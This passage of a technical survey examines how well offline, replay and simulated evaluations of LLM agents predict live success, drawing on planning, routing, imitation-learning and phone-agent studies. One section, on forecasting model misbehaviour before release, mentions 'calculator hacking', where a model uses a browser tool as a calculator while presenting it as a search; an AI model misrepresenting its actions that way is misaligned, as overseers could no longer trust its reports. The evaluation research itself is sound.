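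These results are encouraging for studies in which an agent repeatedly samples the same few options, such as two suppliers or two wordings of an advertisement. They are also relevant to an agent that receives its subagents' results in groups instead of one at a time. But the bandit assumptions exclude most of what LLM agents do. They require that both options are always available, that choosing one doesn't alter the other, and that a single reward changes an average only slightly. In the file search, a single read determines which file comes next, so a chain of three files needs three phases however the agent divides its reads.

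### Whole plans against agents that act

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., October 2026) reported that agents that acted step by step did worse than agents that wrote their whole plan first, although theory suggests they should do at least as well. The study tested four models on 50 planning tasks from five domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls with a two-gripper robot, delivering packages, balancing server loads and placing hospital patients. Ten of the tasks were impossible. The models read each task in ordinary English, while a hidden formal model written in PDDL, a standard notation for planning problems, determined whether each action was allowed and whether the plan reached the goal.

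In the offline condition, a model received the full description and wrote a complete plan or declared the task unsolvable. Each model did this under six prompting strategies, for 1,200 episodes in total. In the online condition, the model used some tools to inspect the current state and others to change it. An action the rules did not allow ended the episode. This condition tested three agent designs, for another 600 episodes. In the simplest design, ReAct, the model writes brief reasoning before each tool call. Neither of the other two did better with any model. The table gives success on the 40 solvable tasks.

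| Model | Offline, plain prompt | Offline, best strategy | Online, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 65.0% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5% | 27.5% | 7.5% |

Pooled over models and methods, online success was lower than offline success in every domain, by 9 to 23 points. The paper proves that an online agent can always match an offline planner by fetching the task description with four calls, writing the whole plan, and then carrying it out. Every successful offline plan would also have fit within the online limit on calls, so the environment did not make the gap unavoidable.

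The online agents rarely checked the state, which was their one advantage over the offline planners. An average online episode contained 5.8 actions and half a state check, and only 7.3% of actions came directly after a check. Forbidden actions ended about two thirds of the episodes on solvable tasks. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues point out that too little checking can't be the whole explanation, because the offline planners couldn't check anything. They think it more likely that the agents committed too early, taking one action at a time without a complete plan and relying on outdated beliefs about the state. This explanation fits the logs, but they did not test it, for example by making the agents write a full plan before the first action.

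Agents in the study also had little to gain from observation, because the tasks were deterministic and fully described. No observation could change which action was best, so the best fixed plan was as good as the best adaptive one. An online agent could still benefit from noticing its own mistakes, but episodes ended at the first forbidden action, which removed much of that benefit. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues acknowledge that merely reporting forbidden actions, without ending the episode, would favour the online agents. They ran each configuration once, on older models that do not reason at length before answering, and current agents may well behave differently.

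This result means that batched studies cannot safely treat a score from plans written in advance as a lower bound on live performance. Such a score would have overstated GPT-4o's online success by 17.5 points with the plain prompt and by 37.5 points with the best one. The ranking of models was affected much less. The four models rank in the same order with the plain prompt as with ReAct, and the best strategies swap only the bottom two, which are one task apart offline.

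### Agents that plan first and agents that replan

Replanning should matter more when facts are hidden at the start. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a coin hidden in a building of nine rooms. Some agents planned only as far as the connections they had already seen. Others guessed the missing connections, planned all the way to the coin, and replanned when a move failed. With a full map, the two approaches mostly performed the same, as the rule predicts. Without one, they found the coin about equally often, but the guessing agents made many more failed attempts. When given accurate statistics about how the rooms usually connect, the guessing agents needed about 40% fewer model calls than the others. The success rates are similar only because the guessing agents could replan after a failed attempt, which a design with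 one planning phase would not allow.

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, came closer to a direct test. They ran every task both with a fixed plan and with one that the agent could revise after each step. Each cell shows success with replanning, followed by success with the fixed plan.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
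|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 63.3% / 55.6% | 66.2% / 55.0% | 55.0% / 51.5% |
| WebArena (websites) | 38.9% / 37.2% | 31.5% / 36.4% | 36.4% / 29.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 39.5% / 37.2% | 23.9% / 30.3% | 17.0% / 24.7% |
| Mind2Web (recorded web tasks) | 5.3% / 4.8% | 3.2% / 3.6% | 11.4% / 14.7% |

Replanning beat the fixed plan with all three models on ALFWorld, where an agent searches rooms for objects and what it finds determines where it should look next. Part of that advantage may come from the step limit, since the agents finished all the steps of their fixed plans in only 54% to 73% of these tasks. On the other benchmarks the results are mixed, and several of the differences are within the variation between runs. DeepSeek did slightly better with replanning on every benchmark, while the other two models scored six to eight points lower with replanning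 on software repair. A plain ReAct agent with no plan did worse than the fixed plan in seven of the twelve pairings, so being able to react evidently does not always help.

*Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues, 2026) compared web agents that wrote a plan once with agents that rewrote it at every step. It used 158 WebArena tasks that agents without an explicit plan had failed in all 25 attempts, with five runs per task. For the same model and style of plan, the agents that rewrote their plans solved at least as many tasks at least once. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, they solved 9.5% of the tasks, compared with 5.7% for agents with fixed plans. But agents with fixed plans succeeded more consistently on the tasks they could solve, so the overall success rates were close, at 3.7% and 3.0%. The agents that rewrote their plans often got stuck in loops, lost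 track of their progress or ticked off subtasks too early. The fixed plans removed only part of the feedback, because the model carrying them out still saw each new page before it clicked.

*Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs through Structural Context Modeling and Semantic Dynamics* (2026) reports that the success of an agent with a precomputed plan fell to nearly zero in settings with uncertainty, hidden facts or irreversible side effects, although the agent abandoned hopeless attempts sooner than more adaptive agents did.

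Evidence that planning helps, which is sometimes cited in favour of fixed phases, often comes from agents that keep revising their plans. In *Pre-Act*, Rawat, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had closed-loop agents write a multi-step plan and update it after every tool result. On one customer-service dataset, GPT-4-turbo chose the right kind of action on 54% of turns with this method, compared with 44% with ReAct.

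### When code makes the agent's choices

In all these comparisons, a model wrote the plan. In the refund study, code fetches the documents, which adds a different error because it can hide the agent's own mistakes. The live agent succeeds at least 77.4% of the time, counting only the two successful paths worked out earlier. Its success rate would be 87.4% at most, if the 10% of runs that don't begin with the order lookup all succeeded. With fixed phases, code always supplies both documents, so the model succeeds 95% of the time if it decides as it would live.

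If a fifth of the orders were bundles that the fixed design could not resolve, its score would drop to 0.8 × 95% = 76%. If the live agent handles bundles and other orders equally well, that is close to the live figure, but only because two unrelated errors cancel.

The fixed-phase study would still give the wrong estimate of a treatment's effect. Suppose the shop adds a line to the prompt reminding the agent to read the rules, and the agent then always does so after looking up the order. Live success rises by 8.1 points, from 0.774 to 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 on the runs that begin with the lookup. The same line has no effect in the fixed-phase study, because code already fetches the rules every time.

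## Replaying recorded steps: decisions scored in states the agent would not reach

In a replay study, a recording determines what the model reads at each step, rather than code as in a fixed-phase study. Suppose the shop's logs come from a clerk who looked up every order, fetched the rules each time and then decided correctly. The researcher compares the model's answer at each step with the clerk's. If the model doesn't fetch the rules, the researcher marks an error, but the next request still contains the rules the clerk fetched.

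Each answer shows how the model responds to the history in its request. Combining the answers into a claim about a whole run is a problem because it assumes that the rest of the recorded trajectory would still have happened after a different action. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) states this assumption for agents that operate phones. It adds that a history rebuilt from a log may leave out the reasoning the tested model would have written at earlier steps.

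### The states a policy visits

An LLM agent chooses each action from the whole history, so the history serves as its state. Let $d_\pi^t(h)$ be the probability that a live run of policy $\pi$ has history $h$ at step $t$. Live runs are on-policy: they draw their histories from $d_\pi^t$. Replay is off-policy, because it draws them from $d_\beta^t$, where $\beta$ is the policy that made the recording. The environment terms again cancel in the ratio:

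$$\frac{d_\pi^t(h_t)}{d_\beta^t(h_t)} = \prod_{s=0}^{t-1}\frac{\pi(a_s \mid h_s)}{\beta(a_s \mid h_s)}$$

*Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the same relation for single tokens and notes that small differences at early positions can accumulate into a large mismatch later.

In the kettle case, the clerk always takes the first two actions, and the tested model takes them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8. The model therefore reaches the clerk's third state in 72% of its live runs. In another 18%, it looks up the order and then decides without the rules, which never happens in the clerk's logs. In replay, the model pays correctly 95% of the time at the last step. In live runs that begin with the lookup, it pays correctly 86% of the time (0.774/0.9). Replay shows that the model often skips the rules, but it doesn't measure how much skipping them reduces correct payments.

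Lauffer, Deng and colleagues measured this shift in software repair in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025). They converted the trajectories of weaker "student" agents and stronger "expert" agents into numerical vectors, and found that the two groups' vectors moved further apart as the runs went on. In one example, a student spent its first 29 turns looking for a bug without finding it, and an expert's logs are unlikely to contain anything similar. Lauffer and colleagues then let students begin runs and experts finish them, and trained new models on the experts' part. These models solved 13% to 14% more tasks, in relative terms, than models trained on complete expert runs, so an agent's decisions in states missing from expert logs evidently matter.

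### How a small error rate can grow

Suppose the recording comes from an expert who always takes the one right action. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of replayed steps on which the tested model chooses a different action, averaged over the $T$ steps of a run. Each step of a live run gets a penalty between 0 and 1, for instance 1 if the agent wastes the step.

Until the model first departs from the expert's choices, it sees only states that the expert would also see. If its error rate at step $t$ is $\varepsilon_t$, the probability that it has departed by then is at most $\varepsilon_1 + \ldots + \varepsilon_t$, which can't exceed $T\varepsilon$. After that it may be in states about which the recording contains no evidence, and in the worst case every remaining step costs 1. Each of the $T$ steps therefore adds at most $T\varepsilon$ to the expected cost:

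$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Here $J$ is the expected total cost of a run and $\pi^*$ is the expert. The bound is from Ross and Bagnell (2010), *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. With an error rate of 0.01 and 20 steps, the model may lose up to 4 steps per run. It can lose that much if it makes an error at the first step in 20% of runs, each of those errors wastes the whole run, and it makes no other errors on the expert's states. Its average error rate is then 0.2 / 20 = 1%, and its expected loss is 0.2 × 20 = 4 steps. If the errors are spread evenly over the steps, the worst-case loss is about 2 steps.

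Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proved a milder bound for errors measured on the model's own states. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. They compare runs in which the model acts for the first $k$ steps and the expert finishes. Moving the handover one step later adds one action by the model, which differs from the expert's with probability $\varepsilon_t$ and then costs at most $u$. Summing over all the steps gives

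$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

If the expert can recover from any mistake by losing only one step, $u = 1$ and the expected loss is at most 0.2 steps instead of 4. But if a single mistake can ruin the run, $u$ can be as large as 20 and the bound is 4 again. A replay study can't establish either condition. To measure errors on the model's own states, the researcher has to run the model live and ask the expert what to do in each state the model reaches.

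An agent with a replay error rate of 1% could therefore lose almost nothing or as many as 4 steps in 20. At 5%, $T^2\varepsilon$ equals 20, so the bound allows a loss of all 20 steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no method of learning from an expert can avoid this quadratic growth in $T$ without further assumptions.

LLM agents usually sample their actions, and several actions may be right. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) derives a quadratic bound for conversations without assuming a single right answer. It replaces the error rate with the distance between the two policies' action probabilities, and shows that the mismatch between their histories grows by at most that distance on each turn. Match rates can also rank policies wrongly within a single step. *GUI-Libra* (2026) gives an example in which one policy matches the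 recorded action 40% of the time and succeeds 50% of the time, while another matches only 20% of the time but succeeds 90% of the time because it usually chooses a valid alternative.

### Switching models in the middle of a run

These bounds describe worst cases, and only an experiment can show how far real agents depart from the recorded path. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) ran one to test a common method of evaluating routers, programs that choose a model for each call so that cheap models can handle the easy ones. Developers often evaluate a router on logged runs. Where it would have switched models, they substitute the other model's recorded output and assume that nothing else changes.

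Gonuguntla switched models in live runs instead. The agent, mini-SWE-agent, repairs software through shell commands and had a limit of 50 steps. It worked on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B at temperature 0. One model first ran each task to the end. Gonuguntla then restarted the run from the points 30% and 70% of the way through, each time executing the recorded commands up to that point in a fresh container and supplying the recorded history. The other model continued from there in the swap arm, and the same model continued in the control arm.

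Six sweeps of 30 tasks each tested both directions of swap on tasks of all difficulties, on easy tasks, and on easy tasks with a reminder about the step limit. This came to about 900 runs, including 717 scored forks. The environments were rebuilt almost perfectly, with only one of 11,702 repeated commands returning a different exit code.

The table pools the three sweeps in each direction. A recorded state is valid if the new run issued exactly the same commands as the original up to that point. Edit distance is the share of later commands that would have to change to turn one run into the other.

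| Swap and fork point | Valid states, control | Valid states, swap | Edit distance, control | Edit distance, swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B to 14B, at 30% | 27.3% | 3.2% | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| 4B to 14B, at 70% | 62.7% | 34.4% | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| 14B to 4B, at 30% | 73.8% | 8.0% | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| 14B to 4B, at 70% | 85.8% | 39.4% | 0.16 | 0.61 |

After an early swap, a replay study would have scored 92% to 97% of the remaining decisions in states the new run never reached. About three quarters of the early swaps immediately led to a different command. The measure is strict because it treats commands with different text as different even if they have the same effect, and counts nothing after the first difference as valid.

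The control arms measure the noise floor, which is how much repeated runs of the same model differ under the same settings. Even at temperature 0, the 4B model departed from its own earlier run in 90% to 96% of control forks, and the 14B model in 50% to 53%. The 4B model ran in FP8, a format that stores numbers in 8 bits, and the 14B model in AWQ, a method that typically compresses a model's weights to 4 bits. Gonuguntla concludes that repeatability depends on the serving configuration. But the models also differ in size, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of format.

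Without the controls, the two early swaps would look about equally disruptive, with edit distances of 0.94 and 0.90. Subtracting the noise floor leaves 0.27 for the swap from 4B to 14B and 0.66 for the swap from 14B to 4B. The second figure is clearer evidence of a gap because the 14B model's repeated runs were much more alike than the 4B model's.

Swaps also changed whether the task succeeded five times, on three tasks. This never happened in the 359 control forks. Gonuguntla tested whether the results could have been predicted from logs, using the new model's own complete run on the same task as the forecast for each swap. In five cases either the forecast or the actual run was a success, and the forecast was wrong in all five. It missed three successes and predicted two that did not occur. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of the five. The forecasts matched the outcome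 in 97% to 100% of all cases only because nearly every run failed.

The code changes were also hard to predict. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between predicted and actual changes was between 0.00 and 0.11. Noise explains part of this low similarity, since repeated runs of the same model reached a similarity to each other of only 0.31 for the 4B model and 0.53 for the 14B model.

The study used two small compressed models from one family, one agent program and one benchmark. Two stronger models might agree on the next command more often than these did. The original runs solved 0% to 3% of the tasks, but this barely weakens the finding about valid states, because agents' histories can diverge whether or not the agents succeed. The evidence on outcomes is much weaker because it comes from only a few tasks. The experiment also did not test whether replay would rank routers in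 the wrong order.

Scores on recorded steps can also be far too pessimistic. In *TwinRouterBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) score routers on recorded histories and in live runs. For each recorded step, they searched for the cheapest class of model that still let the run succeed. A router fails the whole trajectory if it chooses a weaker class at any step. One rule-based router failed 39 of 40 recorded software-repair trajectories, but in live runs on 100 other tasks it solved 73, one fewer than Claude Opus 4.6 solved when handling every call. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the tasks differ and the live ones come from only two software projects. But part of the gap is probably due to the scoring rule, which fails a recorded trajectory for a single weak choice, whereas a live agent can see that a test has failed and try again.

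### Replaying a single response

Replay has a better record when the researcher needs to predict only one response. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a method used at OpenAI. Before releasing a model, the team takes conversations with an earlier model, removes a reply and has the new model write it instead. Automated graders measure how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occur in the new replies. After the release, the team applies the same graders to real traffic and compares the rates. The study used about 1.3 million conversations with models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

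OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, an error of this size means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories than assuming the previous model's rate would hold. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, they were more accurate in 8.

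To find out how much of the error came from using another model's conversations, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue conversations recorded with GPT-5.2 and others recorded with GPT-5.4 itself. If the test environment had matched production perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The biggest errors came mainly from differences between the two environments, such as the software used to sample replies and how tools behaved.

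This result is compatible with Gonuguntla's. Users wrote a large part of each conversation, the two models belonged to the same series, and the forecast covered only one reply, so a departure from the recording couldn't affect later steps. Replaying an agent that runs 50 commands in a row has none of these advantages.

### Reweighting the recorded runs

The standard statistical repair for off-policy data is importance weighting. The researcher counts each recorded run more heavily if the tested policy is more likely to produce it than the recording policy was:

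$$w(\tau) = \prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\beta(a_t \mid h_t)}, \qquad S(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \beta}\left[w(\tau)\,R(\tau)\right]$$

Here $R(\tau)$ is 1 if the run reached its goal and 0 otherwise. Suppose the recording agent fetched the rules in half of its runs and the tested agent would do so in 72%. Each run with the rules then gets a weight of 0.72/0.5 = 1.44, and each run without them gets 0.28/0.5 = 0.56. If 50 of 100 recorded runs include the rules, their weights add up to 72 and the others' to 28, which matches the tested agent's split of 72% and 28%.

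Unequal weights make the average depend on fewer runs. With $n$ recorded runs, the effective sample size is roughly $n/\mathbb{E}[w^2]$. In the example, the mean squared weight is 0.5 × 1.44² + 0.5 × 0.56² ≈ 1.19, so 100 recorded runs provide about as much information as 84 live ones. This loss is small for one decision, but it multiplies over a run. If the mean squared weight is 1.2 at each of 50 steps, regardless of the earlier steps, then it is $1.2^{50} \approx 9{,}100$ for the whole run, and 100,000 recorded runs provide about as much information as 11 live ones.

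*Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi et al., 2026) proves a result of the same form for simulated users. If the variance of the ratio between real and simulated behaviour is at least $\eta$ on every turn, the variance over a conversation of $T$ turns is at least $(1+\eta)^T - 1$. Weights with a mean of 1 and a mean square of 1.2 have a variance of 0.2, so the two calculations match.

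Ratios between language models can be much more extreme than this. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the weights of whole runs spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude on four agent benchmarks. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 keeps the estimate within a sensible range, but a single run then tends to receive almost all the weight. Doubly robust methods, which combine weighting with a learned prediction of each run's result, also did badly in the paper's tests.

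More recordings won't help if the recording policy never takes an action that the tested policy needs. Yu, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation*, state the usual requirement, called coverage, that the recording policy must have some chance of reaching every combination of state and action that the tested policy can reach. The clerk's logs don't meet this requirement because the clerk always fetched the rules, so no weighting of the logs can show how the model decides without the rules.

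Coverage is much harder to achieve when agents write free text than when they choose from a short list of actions. Two agents can perform the same lookup with the arguments in a different order, or after different reasoning, and each may be extremely unlikely to produce the other's exact words. The requirement may still hold formally, because a model that samples from its full vocabulary gives almost any text some probability. If both agents run at temperature 0, a recorded run has weight 1 when the tested model would repeat it word for word and 0 otherwise. The method also needs the probabilities that the recording model gave to its own words, which are often unavailable for closed or discontinued models.

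### Running the agent in a learned environment

A world model removes the need to reweight recorded runs. It learns from them how the environment responds to actions, and the tested agent then acts inside the model. The learned model replaces $P_{\text{env}}$, while the policy terms stay unchanged and are conditioned on a history the agent builds itself.

Liu and colleagues built such a system, called ADWM. It compresses each observation into a list of numbers. After every action, it uses diffusion to generate the next observation's numbers, starting from random noise and removing it in stages. An adapter turns the result into input that the agent's language model can read. The agent then chooses its next action, and another component predicts the reward. The rewards, averaged over many simulated runs, estimate how well the agent would do live.

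Liu and colleagues tested ADWM on question answering, science experiments, household tasks and online shopping, using recordings from a different policy than the one under test. They made versions of each tested agent that varied in strength by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones. They then ran every version live and compared the resulting ranking with ADWM's. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order and −1 for a reversed one, averaged 0.82 over six comparisons and was never below 0.67. Plain importance weighting averaged −0.61. The best of the older methods, importance weighting with rescaled weights, averaged 0.48, and Liu and colleagues attribute some of its high scores to rounding errors.

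These results are promising, but the test was easy, because copies of one agent that differ in how often they act at random are easier to rank than different models of similar strength. Most comparisons had only five points, and for one household agent the 95% confidence interval for the correlation ran from −0.91 to 1. A good rank correlation also doesn't show that the estimated success rates are right, so the evidence supports claims about how agents rank but not about how often they succeed.

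ADWM also steers its simulated observations towards those that fit the tested agent's likely later actions. This could bias the simulation, because a real web page doesn't depend on which model will read it. However, removing the steering lowered the correlation on the shopping task from 0.90 to 0.30. The steering uses the internal calculations of the agent's language model, which researchers can't access for most commercial models.

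A simulator trained on logs can also reproduce the results of the agent that was recorded instead of those of the agent being tested. Tennenholtz and colleagues give the example of a shopping agent that recommended two items equally often. Customers bought one item 80% of the times it was recommended and the other 20%, so half of the recorded conversations ended in a purchase. If developers label each conversation by its outcome and train a simulated customer to follow the label, the simulated customers buy half the time. A new agent that always recommends the better item would sell to 80% of real customers, but its simulated sales stay at 50%. Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend conditioning the simulator only on facts fixed before the conversation, such as the customer's patience, or on a state that it updates each turn from the conversation so far.

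A general-purpose language model can simulate the environment without any such training. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 runs of the coding agent Codex by OpenAI employees. GPT-5.5 redid the final turn of each run while GPT-5.4 generated the results of its tool calls. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw the real and simulated versions side by side and had to pick the real one. When the simulator had no extra help, the judge picked the simulated version in 11.6% of pairs. This rose to 49.5% when the simulator was given the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge could not tell the two versions apart.

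The test measures whether tool results look real, but a result can look real and still be wrong. If the simulator has a copy of the code, it can run some commands and return their true output. The original run supplies the exact answer to any tool call that the new model repeats, but Williams and colleagues note that it is less useful when the new model takes a substantially different path.

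## Whether step accuracy predicts task success

Replay studies usually report step accuracy, but a shop wants to know how often the agent will finish the job. The simplest conversion multiplies the chances. If an agent is right on 95% of steps and a task takes 20 steps, it finishes the task with probability

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

Small differences in step accuracy become large differences in predicted task success. Over 20 steps, 94% step accuracy gives a 29% success rate, and 96% gives 44%. The formula, step accuracy raised to the power of the number of steps, assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, that any mismatch makes the run fail, and that the model is as accurate live as in replay.

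If the first assumption is wrong, the predicted success rate can be too low or too high. Suppose the agent gets every step right in half of the tasks and 90% of steps right in the other half. Its average step accuracy is still 95%, but it finishes 56% of tasks (half of 100% plus half of 12%). If it instead gets the same one of the 20 steps wrong in every task, its average step accuracy is also 95%, but it never finishes a task.

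A mismatch also isn't always a mistake. In the kettle case, an agent could fetch the refund rules first and look up the order second. Replay marks its first action as wrong, although the agent would have the same information when it decides. If half of all mismatches are harmless, the agent is actually right on 97.5% of steps and finishes 60% of tasks. If an agent can also recover from one mistake per task but not two, it finishes 74% of tasks even at the original 5% error rate.

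Success falls from 74% to 47% if the first mistake raises the error rate on later steps to 20%. That is still above 36%, the share of runs with no errors, because those runs succeed either way. But error-free runs may be less common with live agents than replay suggests. *DigiData* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for example, counts two taps on a phone screen as a match if they are close enough together. A tap that just misses a button could therefore pass, and the next recorded screenshot would show the right page anyway, whereas a live agent would be stuck on the old page. The live agent's history would also contain its own earlier reasoning, including any misreadings. If such effects lower accuracy from 95% to 93%, only 23% of runs are free of errors. Ross and Bagnell's compounding-error bound covers the worst case.

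### Recorded tasks and live tasks

In *UItron*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested agents that operate popular Chinese phone apps. Their recorded test set has 109 tasks and 545 steps, an average of five steps per task, which makes the conversion easy to check. In the table, "offline success" is the share of recorded tasks on which the agent matched every step.

| Agent | Step accuracy | Step accuracy to the fifth power | Offline success | Live success |
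|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B | 75.1% | 23.9% | 22.4% | not tested |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.4% | 27.8% | 29.3% | 38.9% |
| UI-TARS-72B | 80.5% | 33.8% | 32.8% | not tested |
| UItron-7B | 82.7% | 38.7% | 40.5% | 44.4% |
| UItron-72B | 84.1% | 42.1% | 47.4% | 54.1% |

The conversion comes within about five points of offline success for every agent, so the multiplication works fairly well on short tasks. Live success was higher than offline success for all three agents that had both scores. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to a live agent's ability to return to an earlier screen and try again.

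The explanation is plausible, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The live test used only 86 of the 109 tasks, because the others had problems such as failed automatic logins. The two UItron rows also compare different models, since the live version had an extra stage of reinforcement learning. The only remaining comparison is UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which gained 9.6 points. If it had failed all 23 dropped tasks offline, its offline success on the other 86 would have been about 37%, and most of the gain would disappear.

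An older study of web agents found a much larger gap. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) presents SeeAct, an agent built on GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read screenshots. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) gives SeeAct's success rate as 12% offline and 36% live. The original paper's figures, for 90 tasks, differ slightly and show that the 12% already counts tasks with up to one wrong step as successes.

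| Agent | Offline, no wrong step | Offline, one wrong step allowed | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL | 4.4% | 24.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4, text only | 1.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| SeeAct | 3.3% | 12.2% | 37.8% |
| SeeAct, with a person locating the page elements | 13.3% | 27.8% | 51.1% |

SeeAct completed 3 of the 90 tasks under the strict offline rule, compared with 34 live. Estimating task success from step accuracy is even less accurate, since SeeAct was right on about 38% of steps, which predicts a success rate well under 1% for tasks of six or seven actions. Zheng and colleagues say the gap arises mainly because a website can have several valid routes, and the recording contains only one. They also saw the agent correct its own mistakes, such as entering a phone number in the wrong format.

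Even when one wrong step is forgiven, offline scores don't match live scores. SeeAct's offline score is about a third of its live score, while FLAN-T5-XL's is almost three times its live score. FLAN-T5-XL is a small model that Zheng and colleagues trained on recorded human demonstrations from the same dataset, so it had learned to choose what the annotators chose. This helps much more in a test scored on matching the annotators than on a live site. The text-only GPT-4 had clearly lower step accuracy than FLAN-T5-XL but completed four more tasks live.

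These models are now very old. The comparison was also not perfectly controlled, because websites had changed since the recordings and the researchers updated dates and replaced tasks that no longer worked. But these changes could hardly explain the difference between 3 successes and 34.

Sager and colleagues treat offline task success as a lower bound on live success because it counts only the recorded route. The strict scores in both tables fit that description. However, the bound holds only if that route still works live and the scoring allows no errors.

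### Ranking agents by step accuracy

Step accuracy might still rank agents correctly. Sun and colleagues, at Meta, tested this with 309 tasks in 37 Android apps. For live runs, a person prepared the phone, watched the agent work and judged whether it had reached the goal. For step accuracy, the researchers compared each agent's actions with recorded human demonstrations of the same tasks. They also had language models judge the live runs, and the table shows the scores from the best of these judges, GPT-4o.

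| Agent | Step accuracy | Live success, human judge | Live success, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 27.8% | 38.0% |
| Meta 1B | 67.6% | 35.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5VL | 49.2% | 39.2% | 46.2% |
| Meta 8B | 70.7% | 42.1% | 48.5% |
| Meta 3B | 70.7% | 44.3% | 49.8% |
| Meta 8B with written reasoning | 72.8% | 47.3% | 53.6% |

The 1B-parameter model led Qwen2.5VL by 18 points in step accuracy but trailed it by 4 points in live success. The 4-point gap is about 13 tasks, so a different set of tasks might have reversed the order. Even then, the 18-point lead in step accuracy would have brought little or no advantage in live runs.

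The likely reason, as with FLAN-T5-XL, is that Sun and colleagues trained their own models on demonstrations from the process that also produced the test recordings, while Qwen2.5VL had no such training. In live tests, the 1B model and Qwen2.5VL did about equally well in apps that appeared in the training data (38.4% and 37.9%). In apps from new categories, the 1B model fell to 18.4%, while Qwen2.5VL reached 40.8%. Step accuracy is therefore especially unreliable for comparing a model trained on a dataset's demonstrations with one that was not.

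Sun and colleagues report Kendall rank correlations with human-judged success, which compare every pair of agents, of 0.72 for step accuracy and 0.94 for the GPT-4o judge. But the six agents' published scores give coefficients that are much closer together, at 0.83 for step accuracy, which reverses one pair and ties another, and 0.87 for the judge, which reverses one pair. The size of step accuracy's error with the 1B model is stronger evidence against it than these coefficients are.

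The judge also gave every agent a higher success rate than the human evaluators did, by 3 to 10 points. The largest overestimate was for GPT-4o's own runs. The judge is a reasonable way to rank live runs cheaply, but its scores can't replace human-judged success rates.

Step accuracy can also rank two treatments in the wrong order. In *UI-S1*, Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained one 7-billion-parameter model in several ways and tested each version on AndroidControl, a set of recorded phone tasks, and on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 tasks in a running Android system. Training the model to imitate the demonstrations gave 56.1% step accuracy on AndroidControl and 21.7% live success on AndroidWorld. Reinforcement learning that rewarded matching each recorded step gave higher step accuracy (59.0%) but lower live success (15.7%). Choosing between these methods by step accuracy alone would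 have meant six points less live success, or about seven fewer tasks completed.

### Keeping the model's own reasoning in the history

Semi-online evaluation replaces part of the recorded history with the model's own output, without running a live environment. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* introduces one version in GUIEvalKit, an open-source testing toolkit. The paper also introduces HyperTrack, a dataset of about 16,000 recorded tasks in Chinese phone apps.

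At each step, the model reads the recorded screen and the history so far, writes its reasoning and chooses an action. The software compares that action with the recorded one and then adds an entry to the history. If $a_t$ is the recorded action, $\hat a_t$ the model's action and $\hat r_t$ its reasoning, the entry is

$$e_t = \begin{cases}(o_t, \hat a_t, \hat r_t) & \text{if } \hat a_t = a_t \\ (o_t, a_t) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

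The model then moves on to the next recorded screen, whether or not it was right.

In the kettle case, the clerk looked up the order, fetched the refund rules and paid the refund. A model might first write that it needs the delivery date and look up the order. This matches the clerk's action, so the next request to the model contains its own reasoning and action. The model might then assume a 30-day limit and refuse the refund. This doesn't match, so the software discards the refusal and the reasoning behind it and enters the clerk's action, fetching the rules, instead. The third request contains the model's first step, the clerk's second step and the refund rules. If the model now pays, its step accuracy is two out of three.

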